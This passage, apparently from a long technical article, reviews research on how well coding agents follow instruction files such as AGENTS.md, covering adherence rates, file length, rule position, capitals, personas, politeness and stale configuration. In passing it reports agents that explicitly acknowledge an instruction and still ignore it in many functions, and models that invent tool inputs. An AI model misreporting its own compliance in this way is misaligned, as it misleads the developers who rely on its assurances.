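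| Measure | No AI configuration | Some AI configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity (how hard the code's logic is to follow) | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +24% | +14% |
| Duplicated code | +15% | +14% |
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |

The code got worse in both groups, but complexity rose about half as much in projects with some configuration. The researchers recommend that teams commit at least a rules file and a coding standard when they start using agents.

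That advice may be sound, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks in the table. Teams that write such files may also review code more strictly or use better models, and some may have added the files only after the agents arrived. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raise all three possibilities and present the result as a hypothesis. The gap between the groups is also uncertain. If we treat the two estimates as independent, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time for complexity and 40% of the time for warnings. These figures are approximate because the two groups share the same comparison projects, but they would have to change a good deal to make the gap convincing.

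Ghimire and Damian cite an experiment in which a language model kept closer to the intended structure when it had an architecture document. They also cite research showing that agents' pull requests often need human corrections to meet a project's own standards. Instruction files might reduce those corrections, but this research doesn't show by how much. Finding out would require comparing the number of corrections, or the minutes a reviewer spends, with and without the file, and none of the experiments described here did that.

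*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) introduces RepoNormBench, a benchmark of 121 tasks that scores agents separately on whether their code works and whether they follow the project's practices. Testing ordinary instruction files on tasks like these would directly address the developers' objection.

### Older models

All of these results come from models that newer ones have surpassed. The ETH Zurich study measured success rates for Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder (InfoQ mistakenly names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, instead of Sonnet 4.5). The other experiments with named models used GPT-5.2-Codex, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has released its 5.5 models.

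The newer models could shift the results either way. They should gain less from an overview if they explore a project more efficiently, but if they follow instructions more faithfully, they could gain more from a useful line and waste more effort on a useless one. The experiments also used Python almost exclusively, which models know very well. Gloaguen and colleagues think that instruction files may matter more for languages and tools that are rarer in the training data.

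## Which instructions agents follow

In the benchmark runs, agents used a tool more often when the instruction file named it, but most lines in these files don't name a tool. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues studied a much wider range of instructions, using code that agents had already written for public projects. They collected 621 versions of instruction files and linked each to the commits that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made while it was in effect, for a total of 6,541 commits in 268 repositories.

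### Checking instructions against commits

A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files, about 24 per version. The researchers looked for instructions that the file stated directly, that called for a concrete action, and that would leave a trace in the commit. "Run the linter" meets only the first two conditions, because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran the style-checking program. Line 3 of the shop's file, on `make test-fast`, would fail for the same reason. The model classified 44.0% of the candidates as meeting all three conditions. A researcher who reviewed 2,114 of them by hand accepted only 27.7%, so the true share is probably lower.

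Another model then wrote ten checking programs and ten tests for each of the remaining 6,552 instructions. Each test paired an invented commit that obeyed the instruction with one that broke it. The researchers accepted a program if it passed at least two tests and one of the other nine programs largely agreed with it. They got an acceptable program for 4,123 instructions. About half of these never applied, because no commit touched the right type of file. That left 2,053 instructions, about one candidate in seven.

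On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits where it applied, but they followed most instructions either every time (54.4%) or never (37.3%). They followed only 8.3% of instructions some of the time.

Some of this split comes from small samples. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and about a quarter had only one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. But chance alone can't explain the split. If agents obeyed every instruction in a random 60% of cases, only 28% of the instructions with three commits would be at 0% or 100%. In the data, 87.3% of the instructions with at least three commits were, as were 86.2% of those with at least five.

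Faulty checking programs are a more serious concern. A researcher read 94 of the accepted programs and found that 67 (71.3%) tested the instruction correctly. The most common fault was treating an example as the rule. If a file says to name each test file after its module, "for example `test_orders.py`", a faulty program might require that exact name for every test file and fail almost every commit. Other errors make adherence look too high, because most of the programs return "compliant" when a commit contains nothing to check. The researchers excluded commits without the right type of file, but some irrelevant commits probably remained.

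Voria and colleagues can't tell whether these errors, taken together, raise or lower the average. The errors may well exaggerate the split, because a faulty program tends to return the same result for every commit.

### Differences between categories and agents

Adherence also varied with the subject of the instruction. These are the larger categories:

| Category | Instructions checked | Average adherence |
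|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Agents followed instructions on implementation details more often than instructions on testing. This was the only difference between categories that remained significant both when the researchers required at least three commits per instruction and when they required five. In the full sample, agents also followed instructions on development process, such as how to word commit messages and name branches, significantly less often than instructions in three other categories. Only 14 of these process instructions had at least three commits, and only seven had at least five. Average adherence to them was even lower, at 25.0% and 21.4%, so the difference may be real, but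 the sample is too small to confirm it.

Copilot followed its instructions more often (66.0%) than Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%). Its lead over Claude Code held in both stricter samples, but its lead over Codex did not. Because each agent worked on different projects with different instruction files, even the lead over Claude Code doesn't show that Copilot is better at following instructions. Copilot's instructions may have been easier to follow.

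### What the agent would have done anyway

The study doesn't compare agents' behaviour with and without the instructions, so a line that agents always follow may have no effect. Instructions that agents never followed are more informative because, if the checking program is right, they can't have made the behaviour more common in the commits it checked.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, examined 160 cases in which an open-source project added or changed a rule for an AI coding tool such as Cursor. The project files' average compliance rose from 49% before the change to 72% after. The new rules may have caused much of this increase, but the researchers did not compare these projects with similar ones whose rules stayed the same. Of the 99 developers they surveyed, 78% said they changed rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, so some improvement would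 be likely anyway through regression to the mean. Developers could also have corrected the old code by hand when they changed the rule.

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules in places such as the system prompt, project files and the user's messages. They also ran tasks with a rule left out to see what models did by default, and labelled some of the other rules by judgement. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that came up. Every model did worse on rules that went against the default, by 3.6 to 7.4 points, with Claude Opus 4.7 falling from 85.9% to 78.6%. Average adherence therefore somewhat overstates how well agents follow instructions.

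The size of that difference is uncertain because a language model helped judge 87% of the results, and in an earlier check such a judge agreed with people only 69% of the time. On the rules that a program could check without a judge, the average difference was 13 points, but these rules also covered a different mix of subjects.

### A comment that agents never add by themselves

McMillan avoided the problem of defaults by asking for something no agent would do by chance. Claude Code had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, and the stated reason was that an internal audit system needed it. The comment never appeared without the instruction, so the adherence rate equals the instruction's effect.

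The experiment comprised 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a web project written in TypeScript. McMillan varied four features of the instruction file and ran 50 sessions for each version, ten on each of five tasks. A program then checked every function:

| Feature | Versions | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
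| Position in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting line in a second file | Absent and present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four features made a detectable difference. The shortest file had the lowest compliance rate of the four lengths, the opposite of what the folk theory about short files predicts.

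The contradicting line said to put comments only above functions, never inside them. The agent added the marker just as often with that line as without it. The marker instruction was more specific and came with a reason, which may be partly why the agent still followed it. This conflict was between two instruction files, whereas Xu and Wu studied a conflict between file and code.

### How large an effect the experiment could miss

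McMillan calculated Bayes factors to tell whether the effects were absent or just too small to detect. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit a range of possible effects chosen beforehand. The data favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and about 19 to 1 for the contradicting line. These ratios changed under different assumptions about the likely size of an effect, but never fell below 4 to 1.

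These two results therefore have positive support. For length, the calculation tested only for a steady rise or fall in adherence as the file grows, so it could miss a rise followed by a fall. The results for position and the number of files have no such support.

In simulations based on data from the main experiment, the design had at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point difference for any of the four features. For a 10-point difference, the chance was 99% for position and for the contradicting line, 82% for the number of files, and 70% for length.

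McMillan also concludes, too strongly, that the results exclude effects of more than about six points for position and for the number of files. Six points is the margin of error on each side of the observed difference. The marker was 5.9 points less common with the instruction on the last line than on line 2, so the interval runs from roughly zero to a disadvantage of 12 points. The interval is similar for the version with four files, which was 6.0 points below the version with one. The real intervals are probably wider, because the margin is calculated as if functions from the same session were independent.

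### The task and the functions already written

The task made far more difference than the file. When the agent refactored a sidebar, 45.1% of its functions had the comment, compared with 71.3% when it built a new analytics page. The two tasks involved similar numbers of functions, averaging 17.5 and 15.0 per session. The sidebar was the only task that consisted mainly of changing existing code, but the two tasks also differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that agents follow instructions less well when they edit code than when they write it.

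Adherence also fell as a session went on. On average, each additional function multiplied the odds of adding the comment by 0.944. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. At 80% adherence, they are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. Ten functions later:

odds = 4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25

adherence = 2.25 / (1 + 2.25) ≈ 69%

The pattern behind this average varied widely between tasks. On the analytics page, each additional function multiplied the odds of adherence by 0.831, enough to lower adherence from 80% to 39% over ten functions. When the agent built a login system, adherence dipped early and then recovered. Adherence also varied with the type of code. Agents kept marking functions in the files for whole pages and layouts, but in the files for the analytics page's smaller components, the share of marked functions fell from 98% among the first three functions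 of a session to 14% from the sixteenth onwards.

About two thirds of the sessions had at least one omission, and in half of these the first omission came by the fourth function. Agents still marked 55% of the remaining functions, so they did not drop the instruction entirely. One possible explanation is that each unmarked function stays in the prompt as an example for the next, but the experiment can't test this.

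McMillan did not plan to study the decline and noticed it only while analysing the data, but the effect was in the same direction with Claude Opus 4.6 and on a second project. Ordinary conversations provide some support too. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a benchmark in which models had to observe constraints over 50 turns. Adherence to even a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. A developer who checks only the first few functions of a long session may therefore overestimate how well the agent follows instructions.

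The agent's assurances are also a weak guide to whether it will comply. In about one session in ten, it explicitly acknowledged the instruction, but it still left the comment out of 28% of the functions in those sessions, compared with 37% in the others.

### One model's rate doesn't predict another's

With the same instruction file, 67.7% of Sonnet 4.6's functions had the comment, compared with 54.9% of Opus 4.6's, although Opus was the more capable model. Sonnet's rate on the second project was 56.7%.

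In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same instruction on newer models. They added it as the last line of real projects' instruction files and ran 86 Python tasks. They counted a session as compliant only if every function had the comment. When the instruction was worded plainly, Claude Opus 5 complied in 78.0% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 5 in 71.6%. Two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, complied in 6.7% and 1.3%. These two ran in Qwen Code instead of Claude Code, so the tool may account for part of the gap.

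By the same strict standard, only about 34% of the Sonnet 4.6 sessions in McMillan's main experiment complied. This doesn't measure how much models have improved, because three of McMillan's five tasks needed 15 or more functions on average, and each extra function is another chance to fail. But the results show that a team switching to a different model or tool should check again which instructions its agent follows.

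### Hundreds of instructions at once

McMillan measured adherence to one instruction as the rest of the file grew. Other benchmarks measure how well a model follows many instructions at once. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. With 500 words, the best model included 68%. Models also favoured words near the start of the list. According to Kutomanov, this preference was strongest with lists of 150 to 200 words and disappeared with the longest lists.

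The benchmark became the basis for a rule of thumb, now out of date, that models can't follow more than 150 to 200 instructions. Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, repeated the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It reproduced the old curves on three of the original models, then tested four newer ones. All four included every word when asked for 500. DeepSeek V4 Pro began omitting words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them at 5,000.

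An instruction to include a word is unusually easy to follow, since the model only has to use the word once in a long text. Arize acknowledges that the result doesn't prove that models will follow every kind of instruction in a long file.

Benchmarks with more varied rules give less encouraging results. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote essays under up to 160 rules. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, almost every essay broke at least one. Models can score this badly while following most of the rules, because one violation is enough to fail an essay. A model that follows each of 80 rules 97% of the time, independently, will follow all of them in only about 9% of its essays.

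*AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions from real agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. Even the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions. A model that followed each of 12 independent constraints 90% of the time would follow all of them about 28% of the time, so this result is compatible with fairly good adherence to each constraint. The paper advises against overly long instructions because models rarely followed them perfectly. But longer instructions tend to contain more constraints, so models would follow them perfectly less often even if length itself did no harm.

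The method of checking can affect measured compliance as much as the number of rules does. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested up to ten instructions for writing text and up to six for writing code. Kutomanov cites a comparison with ten instructions in which the share of answers satisfying all of them was 21.3% when checked by a program and 65.7% when checked by a judge model. The absolute rates in *Harness-IF* deserve some caution for the same reason.

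The number of rules that apply to the same piece of work probably matters more than the number in the file. An essay written to 80 rules has to follow all of them, but a change to the shop's overdue-orders page might involve only a few of the 80 rules in an instruction file. Even in the tasks that Huang and colleagues designed to exercise their rules, between 10 and 27 of the 25 to 35 rules came up.

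### Do agents follow short files better?

Tests of files between 25 and 500 lines long don't support the belief that a longer file makes an agent less likely to follow a given line, and they provide moderate evidence against a steady decline in compliance. The tests used one easy instruction and mostly one model. A long file might reduce compliance more for a harder rule. Typical files are well within the tested range, since the median `CLAUDE.md` has 485 words.

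Longer files give an agent more rules to break, so a team that adds 50 relevant rules should expect more violations in total. They also cost more to process and are more likely to contain lines that are wrong or contradict each other. These are good reasons to delete particular lines, but a developer who cuts a sound 300-line file to 60 lines just to improve compliance will probably see little benefit.

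A file can also be too long for the software to load in full, as with Codex's 32 KiB limit. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), when the context window is 200,000 tokens, Claude Code has a 40,000-character limit for files that it loads only when the agent needs them. If a file is longer, the model receives the start of it and a note to read the rest, so a line near the end has no effect until the agent opens the file.

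### Do agents overlook the middle?

This belief goes back to experiments with long documents, in which models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or the end, and noticeably worse when it was in the middle. McMillan's 250-line file was only two to three thousand tokens long, much shorter than the documents in which this effect usually appears. A test for a dip in the middle found no evidence of one (p = 0.94). The comment appeared slightly more often when the instruction was on the middle line (64.0%) than when it was on the last (61.8%). These results don't support repeating a rule on the last line of an ordinary instruction file.

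A rule's position can still affect whether a model follows it. In an experiment from *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), two models wrote code from a technical specification. When the researchers moved one rule into a table row without changing its wording, average compliance rose from 23% to 42%. The whole gain came from one model, which rose from 38% to 78%, while the other stayed between 3% and 6%. Stating the rule in both places led to lower compliance than stating it only in the table.

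No single place for the whole prompt seems to work best for all models. *Prompt Design at Scale* found that moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised two models' scores by five to seven points, lowered two others' by two to nine, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Huang and colleagues put contradictory rules in different places and recorded which one nine older models followed. System prompts, project files and the user's messages ranked equally overall, although the user's message comes last. The test covered only four pairs of rules, and individual models often departed from the overall ranking.

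The best evidence for repetition comes from repeating instructions at the end of the whole prompt. Kutomanov describes a 2024 experiment in which models had to remember requirements from earlier in a conversation. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that the models followed by an average of 22 percentage points. The benefit may be smaller for newer models. Repeating a rule inside `AGENTS.md` doesn't do the same thing, because the whole file sits near the start of the prompt. The developer can put the rule near the end by restating it in a later message.

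### Does it help to split the file?

McMillan's four-file version of the experiment kept the marker instruction in the main `CLAUDE.md` and tested whether the other files made the agent less likely to follow it. It doesn't really show what happens when the instruction itself moves to another file, which can also change whether the model receives it at all.

Claude Code can load rules from separate files in `.claude/rules/`. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a developer can limit a rule to certain paths so that it loads only when the agent reads or changes a matching file. A `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder also loads on demand. Loading instructions this way keeps irrelevant text out of the prompt and puts them later in the session, closer to the work they concern.

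The shop could move line 5, on amounts of money, to a rule that loads only for its payment code. But if the agent then calculated a discount in a file outside those paths, it might never receive the line. Line 7, if moved to a rule for `generated/`, might load too late, because the agent could plan a change there before it opens any of the files. None of these experiments compared how well agents follow the same line in a main file and in one that loads on demand.

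## Whether emphasis, personas and other wording tricks work

In the tests so far, a file's length and a line's position made little difference to whether agents followed the line. Developers also try to get better results by changing the wording. In the shop's file, line 1 gives the agent a role, line 7 uses capitals, and line 8 asks for step-by-step thinking. People used such wording in prompts before coding agents were common, and some of it had good evidence behind it at the time.

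### "Think step by step"

In 2022 Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to problems they gave to one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. On a set of arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Holtzman and Tan (2025) explain in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that similar phrases are usually followed by reasoning in the text that models learn from, so the phrase makes reasoning a likely continuation. Written reasoning helps because the model generates each token from the text before it. Once it has written "3 boxes of 12 make 36", it can use 36 in the next step.

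In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated the search for such phrases. They gave one language model a list of earlier phrases with their scores, had it generate new ones, and tested those on school maths problems with another model, PaLM 2-L. The highest-scoring phrase was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the test problems, compared with 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no phrase.

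The test had 1,319 problems, so the 8.4-point gain is unlikely to be luck. But the mention of a deep breath probably contributed little, because another run of the search produced "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%. The researchers also put the phrase at the start of the model's answer, which a developer can't do with an instruction file, and they used a version of PaLM 2-L that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

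The benefit was already less dependable with the next models. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) compared ordinary and step-by-step prompts on four sets of abstract puzzles. The step-by-step prompts improved GPT-3.5's results on two sets and GPT-4's on none. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), GPT-4 often ignored the phrase or gave its reasons after its answer, too late to affect it. A stricter prompt made it give reasons first, but the results were still worse than with no such prompt.

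Model makers then built the trick into training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for one. In its second *Prompting Science Report* (2025), a group at the Wharton business school tested what the phrase still adds. Models without built-in reasoning usually performed slightly better on average with the phrase, but their answers became less consistent. Reasoning models hardly improved and took longer to answer.

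The clearest result for coding agents comes from OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a 2025 model without built-in reasoning. When OpenAI told the agent to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result, the agent's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 4%. The guide doesn't report how many runs produced this figure.

Most current agents run on reasoning models, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now recommends step-by-step prompts only as a fallback when a model's own thinking is switched off. Developers can't switch thinking off on some newer Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, an instruction to write out internal reasoning in the reply can also trigger a refusal, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 may then handle the request. Line 8 is probably harmless because it only asks the agent to think, but "Explain your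 full reasoning before every change" would be riskier.

### "Please" and "I order you"

In an early test of politeness, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that rude prompts often led to worse answers, but very polite ones did not reliably lead to better ones. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) also tested politeness in *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first of the Wharton reports. They gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One version of the prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". Each model answered every question 100 times with each prompt, far more repetition than usual.

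The researchers tested each question 100 times and scored the results by three standards, which required the model to be right in all 100 attempts, at least 90, or at least 51. With the benchmark's standard prompt, GPT-4o passed about 30% of the questions by the strictest standard and about 47% by the loosest.

Politeness made much less difference. Only one of the six comparisons between "please" and "I order" (two models, three standards) was statistically significant. In that one, GPT-4o mini passed 6.6 percentage points more questions with "please" by the loosest standard. GPT-4o passed 4.0 points more with "I order", but chance could explain that gap.

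Accuracy on some individual questions differed greatly between the two wordings, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out over the whole set. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. The researchers did not correct these results for the number of questions they compared, but most of the 20 largest differences would remain statistically significant even after a strict correction.

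These swings explain how a careful developer can come to believe in a trick. Someone who tried both wordings 100 times on one task could find a large, real difference that would not help predict the result on the next task. A line in an instruction file applies to every task, so its average effect matters more than its effect on any one of them. The swings may also have little to do with politeness. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare two equally polite prompts and see whether any small change in wording moves results on single questions this much.

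Telling the models how to format the answer helped more than polite wording did. Without that instruction, GPT-4o's pass rate fell by 8.6 percentage points under the strictest standard, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 12.1. There was no clear difference under the loosest standard, so the instruction seems to have made the models more consistent without helping them solve more questions.

A newer test with GPT-4o also found very little difference in scores between degrees of politeness. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), the model answered 570 questions ten times for each prompt tone. It averaged 88.7% with polite prompts, 88.5% with very polite ones and 88.6% with flattering ones. Scores from repeated runs of the very polite version alone differed by up to 2.1 percentage points.

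Tone may affect cost more than quality. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite prompts led to longer answers, which cost customers more. It estimated that making all prompts impolite instead of polite would add $369,000 a day in revenue.

### Tips and threats

In 2023, when developers first got access to the model behind ChatGPT, some reported that it followed their rules better if they offered it a tip or threatened it with death. Their argument was reasonable, since people in the training text presumably try harder when money or danger is involved. But the reports usually rested on a few outputs, and outputs vary even when the prompt stays the same.

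The third Wharton report tested whether offering a model payment or threatening it changed its performance on difficult exam questions. Neither had a significant effect on average, although performance on individual questions again rose or fell considerably. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 describes bribes and tips as generally unnecessary and recommends starting without them.

In August 2025 Anthropic suggested the prompt "Don't hold back. Give it your all." for designing web pages with Claude 4 models. The stated aim was more complex and detailed designs, so the encouragement works partly as a specification. A developer could ask for such a design directly by listing the features.

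### Expert roles

Anthropic still recommends giving Claude a role, and its example, "a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python", is similar to line 1 of the shop's file. Anthropic says in its guide that a role focuses the model's behaviour and tone, and that even one sentence makes a difference, but it doesn't claim that a role makes the code more correct.

The evidence that personas make answers more correct is weak. The standard prompt in the first Wharton report told the models that they were "a very intelligent assistant", and Meincke and colleagues found no evidence that removing this noticeably changed the average score. In the fourth report, which tested personas directly, expert roles did not reliably make models more accurate on hard factual questions, even when the expertise matched the subject. Roles with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often made them less accurate.

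This asymmetry makes sense if a persona indicates what kind of answer the model should imitate. Asking for a toddler's answer would then lead the model to leave out information it could otherwise provide. An expert persona adds little when the prompt is already worded like a physics exam question. The same probably applies to line 1, because a repository full of Python already gives the agent plenty of evidence that the job calls for a Python programmer.

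But the Wharton group did not test coding agents, and answering exam questions is very different from changing a shop's code over hundreds of steps. A role could still affect how many comments an agent writes or how it explains its work. If the team wants fewer comments, it can say so in the file rather than rely on the agent to infer this from a role with twenty years of experience.

### What capitals do inside a model

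The theory that capitals command attention is partly true in a literal sense. When a language model processes a token, each layer draws on the tokens before it, and numbers called attention weights determine how much it takes from each. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) measured how these weights change when only the case of the letters changes, in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*.

In one study, researchers took exam and reading questions whose correct answers they knew, found the words of the answer in the text, and capitalized them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the small model they studied most closely, the share of attention on those words rose by about two percentage points. Accuracy rose by 1.85 points when the rest of the text was in lower case. All seven text models without built-in reasoning showed the same pattern, with average accuracy gains of up to 8.95 points.

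The researchers also tried alternating case, as in "wRoNg". In Qwen2.5-7B, alternating case raised attention by up to 2.77 points over normal text, slightly more than capitals did, but made the answers worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points. The researchers suggest that the odd spelling makes the word harder to interpret. An attention weight measures how much a model takes from a word and doesn't determine how the model uses it.

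Even the gain from capitals is weak support for writing "NEVER" in an instruction file. The researchers used capitals to mark the answer to a multiple-choice question, which nearly gives it away. The capitals in line 7 mark "IMPORTANT" and "NEVER", words that don't specify which files the rule covers. Obeying the rule also requires two things the experiment didn't measure: the agent has to connect the rule with the edit it is about to make, perhaps two hours into a session, and put the rule ahead of the quickest way to finish the task.

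Capitals also had almost no effect on the two text models with built-in reasoning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B. Attention barely shifted, and accuracy typically changed by less than half a point. Dillitzer and colleagues think the reasoning phase filters out surface features of the text. Results from two fairly small models may not hold for Claude or GPT, but these two are more like the models in current agents than the other seven are.

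One result fits the belief that emphasis works only when it is rare. In Qwen2.5-7B, attention to the answer rose by about two points when only the answer was in capitals, and by 1.16 points when the entire text was. Emphasizing one line may therefore help less as more of the file is in capitals. Claude Code's preamble to the file already contains "OVERRIDE" and "MUST", so an emphasized line in the file is never the only emphasized text in the prompt.

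### How the makers' advice changed

OpenAI and Anthropic can test wording on a larger scale than most developers can, and both now mostly advise against emphasis. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.1 followed instructions more closely and literally than earlier models, so capitals were generally unnecessary. It also warned that the model might attend "too strictly" to emphatic lines in old prompts.

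The same guide often uses capitals, though. It recommends reminding coding agents to keep going until the problem is solved, to look things up instead of guessing, and to plan. Together, these three reminders raised OpenAI's score on SWE-bench Verified by close to 20%. Two of them contain words in capitals, such as "MUST" or "NOT", and the sample prompt has a whole sentence in capitals. OpenAI doesn't report testing the same reminders without capitals, so this result doesn't show whether the capitals helped. The content of the reminders seems a more likely cause, since an agent that stops halfway fails the task.

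The guide also describes how an absolute rule can go wrong. A model told to always call a tool before it replies may invent the tool's inputs when it lacks the information. The guide suggests adding an exception that tells the model to ask the user.

For GPT-5.1, OpenAI advised developers to correct unwanted behaviour by writing clear instructions and checking them for conflicts. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends reserving words like "ALWAYS", "NEVER" and "must" for rules that have no exceptions, such as safety rules. For matters of judgement, such as when to run a search, it recommends describing how to decide. Older models needed more help to stay on track, according to the guide, and instructions left over from them can add noise or make answers mechanical.

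Anthropic's advice changed in a similar way. The company found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 responded more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. Developers had written lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because older models used their tools too rarely, but these lines might make the new models use them too often. Anthropic recommends writing "Use this tool when..." instead.

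Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measured loss on its coding evaluations. One deleted rule, against writing long comments, was wrong for some code and some users. In the new prompt, Anthropic instead asks for code that reads like the surrounding code. Anthropic had also found requests that combined "DO NOT add comments" with an instruction to add documentation where appropriate, and the model had to work to reconcile the two.

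The removal took out many kinds of instruction at once, so it doesn't show the effect of emphasis alone. "No measurable loss" also depends on how sensitive the evaluations are. Anthropic's limit on reply length passed its first tests too, and it later proved harmful. Still, the result is good evidence that a long list of strict rules can become unnecessary when the model changes.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent on emphasis. Its best-practices page for Claude Code still suggests adding "IMPORTANT" or "YOU MUST" to a line in `CLAUDE.md` to improve adherence.

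The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic asks developers to soften emphatic lines because the models may overreact to them, which implies that emphasis has an effect. Overreacting to "ALWAYS run the full test suite" is harmful if the suite takes 20 minutes, but overreacting does no damage when a rule has no exceptions, such as leaving `generated/` alone. The capitals in line 7 are therefore fairly easy to defend, though they would be much harder to defend on line 6.

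The guides don't report how often agents follow the same line in capitals and in ordinary type. Suppose the agent breaks the plain version of line 7 in 20% of suitable tasks and the emphatic version in 10%. The formula for the number of runs gives about 200 runs of each version to detect this difference reliably.

### Prohibitions and positive instructions

Anthropic's guide also advises telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do. Its example replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing paragraphs. The positive version is more informative here because a model can avoid markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists) and still produce something the developer doesn't want.

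A less clear-cut example in the guide replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with a sentence explaining that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The replacement still contains "never", so any advantage must come from the explanation or the missing capitals. Anthropic also recommends giving Fable 5 reasons, because the model can then connect the task to relevant information. Yet Anthropic's suggested instruction for preventing unwanted code changes begins "Don't add features, refactor, or introduce abstractions".

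The experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that prohibitions may work better than positive instructions, but the rules they compared also differed in content. Neither their results nor the makers' guides show that forbidding an action makes an agent more likely to take it. For the shop, "Change the templates, because the next build overwrites `generated/`" would tell the agent what to do and why, which seems more useful than choosing between "do" and "don't".

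### The evidence for each trick

| Trick | Best evidence | Models tested | Tested on coding agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, "IMPORTANT", "MUST" | More attention to the marked words, but almost no effect in reasoning models (Dillitzer and colleagues) | Nine text models, the largest gpt-oss-20B | Only as part of longer reminders, by OpenAI |
| Expert role | No reliable gain in accuracy (fourth Wharton report) | OpenAI and Google models available in 2025 | No |
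| Politeness | No consistent average effect, large swings on single questions (Meincke and colleagues) | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | No |
| Tips and threats | No significant average effect (third Wharton report) | OpenAI and Google models available in 2025 | No |
| "Take a deep breath" | 80.2% against 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" on school maths (Yang and colleagues) | PaLM 2-L | No |
| "Think step by step" | Large gains on older models, little on reasoning models; 4% from a planning reminder (OpenAI) | GPT-3 to GPT-4.1, early reasoning models | Yes, with GPT-4.1 |
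| Prohibition instead of positive instruction | A suggestive pattern in favour of prohibitions, with content and wording mixed (Zhang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes |

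## When to correct, enforce or delete an instruction

Careful wording doesn't help if an instruction is no longer true, and many teams never go back to check. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues examined 441 private repositories from 27 companies and found that teams never changed 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first committing them. Only 217 of the repositories had any such files, which include settings, skills and definitions of helper agents as well as instruction files.

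Some files have never changed because they are new. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that 58% of 6,145 agent configuration files had only one commit, but half of the files were no more than about four months old. Among files from the same period, agent configuration files had a median of 0.4 commits a month, compared with 0.75 for the scripts that build and test projects automatically. Neglect seems milder in popular projects, where 24 of the 100 files examined in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) had never changed.

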